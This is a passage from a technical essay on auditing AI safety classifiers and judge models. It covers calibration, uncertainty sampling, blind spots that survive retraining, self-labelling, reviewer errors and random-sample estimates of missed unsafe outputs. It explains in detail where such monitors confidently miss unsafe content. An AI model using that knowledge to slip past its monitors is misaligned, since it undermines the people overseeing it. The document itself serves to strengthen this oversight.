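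These results come from LLaDA-Guard's own developers. They also ran its trained network as an ordinary verdict model but reported only that version's accuracy, so the calibration advantage could come partly from the underlying language model. ECE and the overconfident error rate also both combine misses with false alarms.

LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so its scores are misleading when harms are rare. If 2% of real outputs are unsafe, the odds of "unsafe" should be multiplied by 0.02/0.98. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a 67% chance of being unsafe, and a score of 0.01 to about 0.02%. A classifier that was well calibrated on a balanced test set would therefore raise many more confident false alarms than its scores imply, and make fewer confident misses. We can expect fewer misses only if the unsafe outputs in real traffic resemble those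 in the test set, and a new kind of attack would not.

### Judge models

Teams also use general language models to judge other models' outputs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text, with sixteen other judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It used the largest probability as the measure of confidence.

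The next table covers two of their datasets, RewardBench and JudgeBench. In both, judges pick the better of two responses. RewardBench includes chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench has harder questions, and one of the two responses is objectively correct. "Confident" means a confidence of 0.9 or more.

| Judge | Dataset | Share of confident verdicts that are wrong | Share of all errors that are confident |
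|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | RewardBench | 2.1% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | RewardBench | 3.5% | 41% |
| JEV | JudgeBench | 6.5% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | JudgeBench | 2.0% | 25% |

On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra's confident verdicts were more reliable than JEV's, but a larger share of its errors were confident because it made far fewer errors overall. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53% of errors on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench were confident. A team that switches to a more accurate judge may therefore have fewer errors to find, but reviewing low-confidence verdicts may catch a smaller share of them.

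Every rate of wrong confident verdicts in the table is below 10%, the maximum that a stated confidence of at least 0.9 allows. A confidence of 1 allows no errors, but JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with that confidence across three datasets, and about 51 were wrong according to the datasets' labels. GPT-6 Astra was right or wrong together with JEV on all but two of the 2,332 verdicts, so disagreement sampling with these two judges could have found at most two of the errors.

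Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. In HaluEval, one of the three datasets, the task is to judge whether an answer agrees with supplied evidence. When a team member rechecked disputed items in a sample of 240 answers, JEV's errors fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6 Astra's from 32 to 4. A review team should have a second person check each apparent confident error before counting it.

Confidence was less informative when the judges were misled. JEV's rate of confident but wrong verdicts was 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was written more elaborately and 7.9% on pairs where the worse answer was. Three judges also checked 200 general responses for false claims without any reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of them, barely above chance, with an average confidence of 0.91. GPT-5.4 agreed on 56.0%, with an average confidence of 0.96. Safety reviewers often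 judge free text with nothing to check it against, so this result is worrying for them despite the small sample.

### How many labels it takes to set a threshold

Li and colleagues' system accepts a verdict from JEV if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the pair to GPT-6 Astra for a second verdict. At a threshold of 0.9, it sent 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6 Astra. These contained 85% of JEV's errors, and the system accepted the other 15% of the errors.

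To choose the threshold, a team labels a small set of items and runs both judges on them. Each item gets a value d, which is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only GPT-6 Astra is right and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule takes the lowest threshold at which the average of d is at least −0.02, a loss of no more than two percentage points. A stricter rule allows for the size of the sample:

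average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labels. Suppose that 100 labelled items include two on which only GPT-6 Astra is right, and d is 0 on the rest. The average is −0.02, so the simple rule accepts the threshold. But s is about 0.14, which makes the left side −0.043, and the stricter rule rejects it.

The researchers repeated the choice of threshold on 2,000 random samples of their preference pairs. With the simple rule, the threshold lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 40–50% of samples, however many labels they used. The stricter rule cut this to about 5% with 96 or 192 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset cut it further, to 0.6% with 96 labels and 0.1% with 192. These simulations drew every item from one collection, so the risk on new data could be higher.

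The stricter rule adds protection but requires more second opinions. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sets of questions, it set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 and sent 74% of the pairs for a second opinion, whereas a threshold of 0.9 would have sent 60%. The combined system was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra.

A hundred labels are enough here because errors are common and every error counts equally, but they would reveal little about rare harms. If a team labelled 100 random outputs from the invented pool's confident safe band, it would have an 82% chance of finding no unsafe output, and the blind spot would have almost no effect on the threshold.

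### Confident errors by models that can give the right answer

A model can be confidently wrong even when it has the information it needs. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected trivia questions that small open models answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked the same questions in different settings. One version opened with a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students taking a test and included deliberate spelling mistakes. The models now got some of the questions wrong.

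The researchers measured certainty in three ways, one of which was the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word). For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above the threshold, so a system that holds back uncertain answers would have let them through. The problem was worse in models trained to follow instructions. About 20% of the basic Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about the same share of its instruction-trained version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9.

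These confident errors were also fairly consistent across the two settings. For the basic Mistral model on one dataset, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error in at least one setting did so in both, compared with 5% for random subsets of the wrong answers.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, tried more natural prompts in *HACK*. The models gave wrong answers to roughly 4–14% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly, even when the prompt only asked for accuracy. For example, Llama 3.1 named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked directly, but the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. The paper's introduction gives a range of 9–43% for such confident errors without specifying the denominator, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 10–40%.

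The researchers tested whether the models held the right answers by shifting the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but only 5–7% on questions they had never answered correctly.

All these experiments used trivia questions and models with at most 27 billion parameters. Still, they suggest an easy check for a team whose safety classifier is a language model: score each output under several wordings of the instructions, and review the outputs whose verdict changes. Most of the confident errors in the first study did not recur as confident errors in the other setting, so the check might catch many such errors. Nobody in these studies tried it on safety verdicts, and it would miss errors that the classifier repeats under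 every wording.

### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It converts a score p to a logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides the logit by a constant T, called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6, which becomes 2.3 and gives 0.91. A score of 0.01 becomes 0.09. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled outputs.

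This can greatly change the number of uncertain outputs. In the invented pool, T = 3 would turn 0.01 into 0.18 and 0.99 into 0.82. Every output would then fall in the uncertain band between 0.1 and 0.9, so a rule that sent the whole band to reviewers would send all 1,000,000 outputs.

A team that can review 5,000 outputs would still review the same ones. With two labels, uncertainty sampling picks the outputs whose logits are closest to zero, and dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order. The same is true of a rule that picks the highest scores. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) make the general point that when a team reviews a fixed number of answers from one end of a ranking, any transformation that preserves the order leaves the selection unchanged.

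Temperature scaling does affect some selection rules. With three or more labels, it can reorder outputs. It also changes the lotteries in the previous section, which use the size of each output's entropy as well as its rank. In the lottery with d = 2, a temperature of 2 would raise the average number of confident misses found from 2.5 to about 9, but the total number of unsafe outputs found would fall from 1,143 to about 240 because the lottery would behave much more like random selection.

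Correcting scores for the rarity of unsafe outputs would move uncertainty sampling even further from the confident misses. The correction subtracts a constant from every logit. If classes were equally common in training and 2% of real outputs are unsafe, an output that used to score 0.98 now scores 0.5. Uncertainty sampling would then pick outputs that the classifier originally scored as almost certainly unsafe.

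A fitted temperature may not suit other data either. Li and colleagues fitted one for JEV on each of three datasets and tested it on new items from the same dataset. NLL improved from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval but worsened from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench. The fitting samples were small, with 32 pairs for JudgeBench. A safety team that collects labels by uncertainty sampling also gets them from the middle of the scale, so a temperature fitted to those labels has to be extrapolated to the extremes.

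### Using a model's internal activations

A team that wants to change which outputs reviewers see needs a signal that ranks the outputs differently. Gulati and Wunder compared a judge's stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Three open models solved maths problems from two datasets, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), and then judged their own answers. The judge's stated confidence was the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. They trained the probe on thousands of labelled answers to predict correctness from the activations during that same judgement.

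Both methods then selected 5% of the test answers for review. The last column gives the highest share of errors any method could catch by reviewing that many answers, which is 5% divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

| Model and dataset | Answers that were wrong | Errors caught by probe | Errors caught by judge score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 48.7% | 26.3% | 82% |
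| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 40.2% | 30.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 25.4% | 20.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10% |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases, and each difference was larger than chance would easily explain. Some of the gains look small because the budget left little room for improvement. For Llama on MATH, for example, nearly every answer the probe selected was wrong.

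A second formula converts the errors caught into the error rate among unreviewed answers:

unreviewed error rate = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share reviewed)

For Gemma on GSM8K this gives 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% with the judge score. Most errors remain in both cases.

The probe's advantage is less certain when more answers are reviewed. At 10% review it was ahead in all six cases, but in two of them the difference could have been due to chance. At 20%, its advantage on GSM8K had shrunk to almost nothing for Gemma and Qwen. The probe also did badly when the researchers trained it on one dataset and used it on the other. In five of those six tests, the judge score, which needs no training, ranked the answers better. The two datasets also differed in numerical precision and in the permitted length of answers, so it's unclear which difference caused the failure.

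These were maths answers, and the study did not report separately how many of the judge's confident errors the probe caught. In the financial-questions study described earlier, rules that used internal states caught more of the confident errors than rules that used only outputs. Given both studies, a probe is worth testing if a team can read its classifier's activations. Companies that rent a model through an API usually can't.

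The team would also need labeled examples of confident misses to train a probe. Outputs from the uncertain band would include almost none, and a random share would add only a few.

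## Recognising errors that survive retraining

Reviewers label many outputs near the middle of a safety classifier's scale, so retraining usually corrects its mistakes there. But errors in a blind spot can survive any number of retraining rounds, because reviewers never see the outputs whose labels would correct them.

### A blind spot over ten weeks

Suppose the invented pool holds one week's outputs, and every later week brings another million with the same make-up. Each week the team reviews the 5,000 outputs with scores closest to 0.5 and retrains the classifier on all the labels so far. The 600 outputs in the blind spot score 0.01, and 300 of them are unsafe. The same steps then repeat every week:

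1. The selection rule ranks the blind spot near the bottom and picks none of its outputs.
2. Reviewers produce no label that contradicts the low score.
3. Retraining leaves the score at about 0.01.
4. The 300 unsafe outputs go out, and next week's selection starts from the same score.

The table also assumes that retraining shrinks the uncertain band by a tenth each week.

| Week (invented figures) | Outputs in the uncertain band | Labels so far | Blind-spot outputs reviewed so far | Unsafe blind-spot outputs released so far |
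|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 300 |
| 5 | about 19,700 | 25,000 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 10 | about 11,600 | 50,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The team sees only the first three columns, which suggest steady progress.

A random share can break the cycle at step 1, though slowly. If 1,000 of the 5,000 weekly reviews are random, reviewers see an unsafe output from the blind spot about once every three weeks, with a 5% chance of seeing none in ten weeks. The cycle can also break at step 3 if labels for other outputs happen to raise the blind spot's score, which depends on the classifier and the data.

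### An error that no number of labels corrects

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example in which the cycle never ends. The data lie along a line in four groups, called A to D here, and "safe" and "unsafe" stand for the paper's two labels.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | safe |
| B | 5% | unsafe |
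| C | 5% | left half safe, right half unsafe |
| D | 45% | unsafe |

The classifier is a single boundary on the line. It classifies everything to the left as safe and everything to the right as unsafe. The learner starts with labels for a few randomly chosen items, fits the boundary to them, and then repeatedly gets the label of the item nearest the boundary.

Groups A and D hold 90% of the data, so a random start of ten labels has about a 35% chance of containing nothing else. The first boundary then falls roughly midway between A and D, which is inside C. The item nearest the boundary is in C, and so is every item the learner selects for labelling afterwards. Labels from C gradually move the boundary to the middle of C, where the classifier is right about A, C and D but wrong about all of B, for an error rate of 5%. A boundary between A and B would be wrong only about the left half of C,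 for an error rate of 2.5%, but the learner never reaches it, even with infinitely many labels.

The error rate at each possible boundary shows why.

| Position of the boundary | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Left of A | 47.5% |
| Between A and B | 2.5% |
| Between B and C | 7.5% |
| Middle of C | 5% |
| Between C and D | 7.5% |
| Right of D | 52.5% |

A small move in either direction from the middle of C makes the classifier worse. A larger move to the left would make it better, but only labels from B would show this, and the learner does not request any because its confidence about B is too high.

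A single label from B in the starting sample can change the outcome. If the other starting labels come from A and D, the boundary must lie to the left of the item from B, and it settles between A and B. The learner then selects only items at the edges of those two groups for labelling, so it never gets the labels needed to correct its error on the left half of C, which is safe. The resulting classifier is the better one, but it still makes a permanent, confident error, this time a false alarm. A more flexible classifier could get all four groups right, but it would need labels from both B and C.

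Ten random labels miss group B 60% of the time, and a hundred miss it less than 1% of the time. The blind spot in the invented pool is much smaller, at 0.06% of outputs, so a hundred random labels would miss it 94% of the time and 5,000 would miss it 5% of the time.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a more cautious learner that avoids the trap. After the first labels from A and D, it keeps every boundary that could still be the best one. These boundaries disagree about B, so the learner requests labels for items there. This is disagreement sampling with a committee of every plausible classifier. Nobody can assemble such a committee for a large neural network, and a few retrained copies may all be wrong about B.

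### Why the starting sample matters

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, show that the example reflects a general property of uncertainty sampling. The zero-one loss is the share of items that a classifier gets wrong. Minimising it directly is too hard computationally, so engineers train on a smoother substitute, such as negative log-likelihood. With randomly chosen labels, each training step on average reduces the substitute. With labels from near the boundary, the result is different:

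average training gradient = η × gradient of the smoothed zero-one loss

Here η is a positive number and the gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Each training step moves in the opposite direction, so on average it reduces a slightly smoothed version of the error rate.

A small move of the classifier's boundary changes the verdict only for items close to it, so their labels determine which way the learner should move it. Items far from the boundary add a constant to the error rate and have no effect on its gradient, even if the classifier is wrong about all of them.

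Uncertainty sampling therefore reduces the right quantity, the error rate, but only in small steps. The substitute losses in the proof have a single low point, but the error rate can have several, like the two in the table above, so where the learner ends up depends on where it starts. The formula is exact only for substitutes that are linear close to the boundary. Negative log-likelihood is not, so it adds a small error term, which shrinks as the selected items get closer to the boundary. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their training loss usually has many low points. It explains the risk for a modern safety classifier but does not show how large that risk is.

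Mussmann and Liang tested the result on artificial data with four clusters. The error rate had four low points, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the classifier at each one misclassified one cluster. When uncertainty sampling started from one labelled example per class, some runs ended at each of the four points. Ordinary training on random data ended at about 20%, so uncertainty sampling could halve the error or double it.

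They then ran 2,860 trials on 22 real datasets, with starting samples of between 2 and 7,000 labels. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling at most starting sample sizes. Larger starting samples reduced both the average error and the variation between runs. However, Mussmann and Liang point out that in the original 1994 paper on uncertainty sampling, training on 999 selected examples gave better results than training on the full set of 319,463 in six of ten categories. A team that starts with a large random sample has a better chance of such gains and less risk of a bad end point.

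Selecting ambiguous outputs for labelling can also leave a model with a lasting error, even when the starting sample includes every group. *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier that averages the positions of each class's items and puts its boundary midway between the two averages. Each round adds a label for an item exactly on the boundary. The paper proves that the boundary always converges, but not always to the correct position.

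In this invented example, two unlucky labels are enough to cause a permanent error. The best boundary is at 5. The learner starts with one safe output at 2 and one unsafe output at 6, so it puts its boundary midway between them, at 4. Most outputs at 4 are safe, but the classes overlap and the one it picks is unsafe. The unsafe average falls to 5 and the boundary to 3.5. If the next output is also unsafe, the unsafe average falls to 4.5. Every later query then lies between 2 and 4.5, so the boundary can never reach 5. With 100 starting labels in each class at the same averages, the same two labels would lower the unsafe average only to about 5.96, and later labels could easily correct the error.

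This can happen only if the classes overlap. Reviewers who mislabel outputs near the boundary create the same overlap, even when the true classes are separate. Penzel and colleagues also note that a finite pool limits the problem. As the learner uses up the pool, it has to select items it is confident about too, and its sample becomes more like a random one. A team that reviews 5,000 of a million outputs gets almost none of this protection.

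### When the model labels its own confident outputs

In the cases described so far, the training data lacks examples from the blind spot. Some systems instead let the model label the outputs that people don't review, which adds those examples with the wrong labels.

Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, trained a model to judge whether a photograph shows compliance with a written safety rule, such as a rule against using a phone while driving. They asked the model about each photograph in two wordings. If the answers disagreed or the model's confidence was low, a person labelled the case. Otherwise the model's answer became the training label. The table gives their results for traffic scenes.

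| Round | New cases | Labelled by people | Labelled by the model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 863 | 637 | 85.6% |
| 1 | 500 | 126 | 374 | 87.8% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 27 | 973 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 38 | 962 | 89.2% |

A model trained on 4,035 labels, all from humans, reached 89.6%. On warehouse scenes, the mixed labels did better than full human labelling, with 89.6% against 83.2%. People had labelled the test cases regardless of the model's confidence, so the comparison is fair for common situations. It is weak evidence about rare ones, because each test set had 500 cases and a situation that occurs once in a thousand cases would probably not appear.

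The fall from 863 human labels to 38 could mean either that the model learned the task or that it became more confident in its mistakes, because both would reduce the number of cases that reach people.

As a safeguard, Ng and colleagues compare each machine label with the nearest group of human-labelled cases and reduce its weight if the labels differ. This helps if people have labelled some of the problem cases. But if the outputs in a blind spot resemble harmless ones that reviewers correctly marked "safe", the comparison will confirm the wrong label.

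In the invented pool, a model that labelled every output in the two confident bands would make 2,420 mistakes in 970,000 labels, an error rate of 0.25%. Few teams of reviewers are that accurate. But the model would mislabel every unsafe output in the blind spot, and its labels would make that error harder to correct. Suppose a random review finds one unsafe output from this group. The reviewer's label might have been the group's only one that week, but the model would have added 599 "safe" labels for similar outputs. A classifier that fitted all these labels would give the group a score of about 0.002, lower than before.

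CoAct, a method for training language models, includes a check on this kind of error. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested it on maths and physics problems in *COACT*. The model answers each question eight times and learns to prefer its most frequent answer to its least frequent one. If enough of the eight answers agree, the preference goes into training unchecked. A threshold of four or five matching answers worked best.

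A judge checks 300 preferences per round, including some with high agreement. The method chooses the high-agreement ones from questions least like those on which the judge has already confirmed the model's preference. In the fourth round with Llama 3 8B, 83–87% of the preferences chosen this way were wrong, compared with 70–74% when choosing those with the lowest agreement within the same high-agreement group. Random picks had substantially lower error rates. These percentages would be far lower for a good safety classifier, since this model got most of the test problems wrong even after training. The judge was GPT-5 and was given the correct answers, which safety reviewers don't have.

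Self-labelling still helped on average. In a version without CoAct's extra generated questions, it raised accuracy from 36.4% to 41.2% on school-level maths, but only from 12.0% to 12.1% on competition problems. After the first round on the competition problems, the full method scored 8.5%, below the 11.4% for random selection. Xu and colleagues think the model was too weak at that stage to label its own data reliably.

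They also prove that machine labels help if their errors are random. If G is the remaining gap to the best possible performance,

G with checked labels only / G with both ≥ √(1 + N_m (1 − 2e)² / N_c)

where N_c is the number of checked labels, N_m is the number of machine labels and e is the machine's error rate, which has to be below one half. With 300 checked labels and 1,000 machine labels that are 10% wrong, the ratio is at least 1.77. The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In a blind spot the errors all point the same way, and a low average error rate does nothing to cancel them.

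Dasgupta's cautious learner also labels its own data, but only when every plausible classifier agrees on the label. The best classifier is one of these, so the inferred label always matches its prediction. A wrong label therefore affects all the remaining classifiers equally and doesn't change their ranking. A single model's high confidence doesn't guarantee that its label matches the best classifier's prediction.

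### Reviewer errors on ambiguous outputs

Human labels also have errors, and selecting uncertain outputs produces more of them. The outputs that confuse a classifier are often the ones on which the policy is unclear or the facts are hard to check. Suppose reviewers mislabel 20% of the outputs in the uncertain band and 5% of the rest. If all 5,000 reviews come from the uncertain band, 1,000 labels are wrong. A random sample from the invented pool is only 3% uncertain outputs, so its error rate is

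0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 5% = 5.45%

or about 270 wrong labels.

An error rate near 20% is plausible for difficult material. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If two reviewers each err independently at rate e on a yes-or-no question, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so agreement of 71–77% corresponds to an error rate of about 13–18% each. This assumes that every response has a right answer, which may not be true of the hardest ones.

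Careless, random errors mostly waste money. If every output in some group is unsafe and reviewers mislabel 20% of them, a classifier that fits the labels will score the group at about 0.8. That score is in the uncertain band, so the selection rule may send more of the group to reviewers, who will mislabel some of those too. Taking the majority label from three reviewers per output would cut a 20% error rate to about 10%, at three times the cost.

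Hard outliers can use up the budget in the same way. Suppose 12,000 of the 30,000 uncertain outputs each week fall under a part of the policy that reviewers can't apply consistently. The classifier gradually learns the other 18,000, and they leave the band, but the 12,000 remain and new ones arrive every week. Since the team can review only 5,000, uncertainty sampling could eventually use the whole budget on outputs whose labels never settle. BALD would skip many of these, because each model in its committee is uncertain about them.

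Recurring errors are more dangerous than isolated ones. Suppose reviewers misread the policy and label nine in ten outputs of one unsafe kind as safe. The classifier learns to score these outputs at about 0.1, and with a little more training they drop out of the uncertain band. The reviewers' labels have then created a blind spot, and the few reviewers who labelled the outputs correctly appear to be wrong. A majority vote makes this worse, because most reviewers share the error. The team can catch the error by having a policy expert label a sample of the outputs that reviewers passed, including some on which they all agreed.

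### Evidence that selection often does little harm

*Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) provides the strongest evidence against these worries. It reports 2,304 experiments on eight collections of news articles, product reviews and other texts, each with 120,000 to 3.6 million training texts. The experiments compared FastText, a small neural classifier, with Naive Bayes, an older method that counts how often each word appears in each class.

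FastText selected many of the same texts even when it started from different samples. Samples from different starts had 43–80% of their texts in common, almost the same as repeated runs from one start (44–81%) and far above the chance level of less than 4%. For Naive Bayes, the overlap between different starts ranged from 14% to 90%, although repeated runs from one start gave identical samples.

The texts that FastText selected were also useful, although older work had warned that uncertainty sampling wastes labels on outliers and near-duplicates. On four datasets, the selected sample contained 45–86% of the texts that determine the boundary of a classifier trained on all the data, compared with 9–21% by chance. A larger model trained on 10–20% of the texts came within 2.4 percentage points of its full-set accuracy on four datasets, and matched it on one. Selecting with five FastText models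 instead of one made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that uncertainty sampling works well for ordinary text classification, but safety review can involve much smaller groups. The classes in these datasets were equally common, so even with 14 classes each held about 7% of the texts, whereas the invented pool's blind spot holds 0.06% of the outputs. If a classifier got all 300 unsafe outputs in the blind spot wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.03 percentage points, too little for any of these comparisons to detect. Different runs can also overlap heavily because they all skip the same group.

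The selected samples were relatively large too. Reviewing 20% of the invented pool would mean 200,000 reviews, enough to cover the whole uncertain band and another 170,000 confident predictions. Prabhu and colleagues also state that they did not study data in which new kinds of input appear over time, as happens when an AI system faces new attacks.

The difference between FastText and Naive Bayes agrees with a finding from engineering. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that monitor structures such as bridges and trigger an inspection when its expected value exceeds its cost. Generative models, which learn what the data in each class look like, performed worse because of the skewed labels. Discriminative models, which learn only how to tell the classes apart, were very robust to them. Naive Bayes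 is generative and FastText is discriminative. The difference is probably because a selected sample misrepresents how common each class is and what its typical members look like, but still shows where the boundary between classes lies.

Most safety classifiers are discriminative, which is reassuring, but discriminative models can still depend on the starting sample. Mussmann and Liang found this dependence with logistic regression, which is discriminative.

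### What decides whether a blind spot closes

A blind spot closes by itself when labels for other outputs raise its score. For a model that computes its logit as a weighted sum of features, one training step on an output x′ changes the logit of another output x by

step size × (label of x′ − score of x′) × similarity of x and x′

where similarity is the sum of the products of their features, and the label is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. For a neural network this holds approximately, if the step is small and similarity refers to how the network responds to the two outputs.

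According to the formula, the reviewed outputs and the blind spot must share features that the classifier uses, and the labels must move its predictions in the blind spot towards the correct answer. In the cats and dogs example, labels for grey dogs could teach the classifier about noses and whiskers, which would also correct its verdict on white dogs. If it still relies only on colour, labels for grey dogs will not help.

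Correct labels can also make a blind spot worse. If the model misses bad advice that is worded much like good advice, and the uncertain band contains mainly good advice, reviewers will correctly label the good advice "safe", and retraining on those labels may lower the score of the bad advice further.

### Signs to look for

A team can test whether an error survives retraining by using confident misses it already knows about from user complaints, incidents or the random share. It sets some of these outputs aside, never trains on them, and records their scores after each retraining. If the scores rise, labels for other outputs are correcting the error. If they stay near 0.01 for many rounds while the classifier improves elsewhere, the error is surviving.

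The team can then add half of the known examples from one group to the training data, retrain the classifier, and check whether scores rise for the other half. If they do, the classifier could learn the group and only lacked labels, so changing the selection rule should help. If they don't, more labels of the same kind probably won't help. The classifier may be too simple, like the single boundary that can't classify both B and C correctly, or machine labels for similar outputs may be outweighing the new ones. The test works only for groups that someone has already found.

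For other groups, the random share is the best source of evidence. The team should count the confident misses in it separately, because the overall error rate can improve while the number of confident misses stays the same. In the invented pool, 1,000 random reviews a week would find about 25 confident misses in 13 weeks. If they found 12 in the next 13 weeks, that would be fairly convincing evidence of improvement. A change from one week to the next would be almost no evidence, because the reviews would find only about two confident misses a week.

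A decline in performance in later rounds is another warning. Hughes and colleagues report that sampling bias showed up as worse maintenance decisions in the later stages of learning, after early gains. A safety team would see this decline only on a randomly drawn test set.

The team can also check how much the results depend on the starting sample. It takes a large set of outputs that people have already labelled, hides the labels, and runs the selection and retraining several times from different random starting samples. If the final error rates differ widely, the starting sample is too small or the selection rule is unreliable. Similar error rates are weaker evidence that the process works, since every run may have missed the same small group of outputs.

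## Measuring what the selection misses

Only the random share of the review budget samples confident misses at a known rate. A team has to decide how large to make that share, and then how to combine a few hundred random labels with thousands of labels for outputs the model selected.

### How many random reviews a team needs

Suppose the team with the invented pool draws 500 of its 5,000 reviews at random. About 480 of them fall in the confident safe band, where 0.2% of outputs are unsafe, so they contain 0.96 unsafe outputs on average. The chance that they contain none is 0.998^480, or 38%, even though the band holds 1,920 unsafe outputs.

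A clean sample does limit how high the rate can be. If a share p of the band is unsafe, n random draws all turn out safe with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of almost exactly 3/n. For 480 draws, the bound is 0.63% of the band, or 6,000 outputs. The classifier gives 18,500 of the pool's unsafe outputs a score of 0.1 or more. The clean sample cannot rule out another 6,000 scoring below 0.1, which would mean the classifier confidently misses about a quarter of all the unsafe outputs.

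| Random reviews | In the confident safe band | Unsafe outputs found there, on average | Chance of finding none | Upper bound if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 0.2 | 83% | 30,000 outputs |
| 500 | 480 | 0.96 | 38% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 1.9 | 15% | 3,000 |
| 1,563 | 1,500 | 3.0 | 5% | 1,920 |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 9.6 | under 0.01% | 600 |

If reviewers find unsafe outputs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One unsafe output in 480 draws gives an estimate of 2,000 confident misses and an upper bound of about 9,500.

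About 1,500 draws from the band give a 95% chance of finding at least one confident miss. That is enough to detect the problem but not to measure it well. A sample of that size contains three confident misses on average, which would give an estimated total of 1,920 in the band and an upper bound of about 5,000.

A precise estimate costs far more. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how platforms could report the accuracy of their automated moderation, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, was only 33%. Calculating recall requires an estimate of how many violations the filter let through, and the number of random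 labels for that is

n = (1 − p)/p × (1.96/r)²

where p is the rate of violations and r is the permitted error as a fraction of p. To get within 20% of a rate of 0.1%, a team needs about 96,000 labels. For the invented band's 0.2%, it needs about 48,000, and even an estimate within 50% takes about 7,700.

Many teams only need to show that the rate is below some limit, which takes fewer draws. With a limit of 0.5%, 600 clean draws would be enough, but if the true rate is 0.2%, the team has only a 30% chance of getting them. With 3,000 draws, it can allow up to eight finds and has an 85% chance of passing. It should fix the number of draws in advance, because a team that keeps sampling until the result looks good will pass too often.

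The team can also combine random samples from several weeks. Retraining the classifier moves outputs from one score band to another, so the team should first rescore the older samples with the current classifier. It also has to exclude any outputs the classifier has since trained on, because the classifier may have learned their labels.

### Drawing extra cases and keeping records

A team that wants 1,500 draws from the confident safe band can take 480 from its random share and draw another 1,020 at random from the band alone. This saves few reviews in the invented pool, where the band holds 96% of the outputs, but it saves many more in smaller groups. The 500 random reviews include only about five outputs from the confident unsafe band, so 95 extra draws there would greatly improve the estimate of confident false alarms.

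When an output is selected for review, the team should record its selection probability and the classifier version. Retraining changes the scores, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the probability afterwards. If several procedures can pick the same output, the team should record the chance that at least one of them does. With independent chances of 0.05% and 15%, that is 1 − 0.9995 × 0.85, or 15.04%. The team also needs the number of outputs in each band, including those it didn't review. Targeted search can find errors much faster, but it can't give an error rate because nobody knows what chance each output had of being found.

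Reviewers sometimes skip an output because it is too long or in a language they don't read. If they skip all such outputs, the group's real selection probability is zero, even if the log records a higher one. The team should send skipped outputs to someone else and report how many remain unlabelled.

Reviewers should not see the classifier's score. Someone who knows that an output scored 0.01 may read it quickly and pass it, and that label would not be an independent check on the score. A separate queue for low-scoring outputs reveals the same information, so the team should mix outputs from all score bands in one queue.

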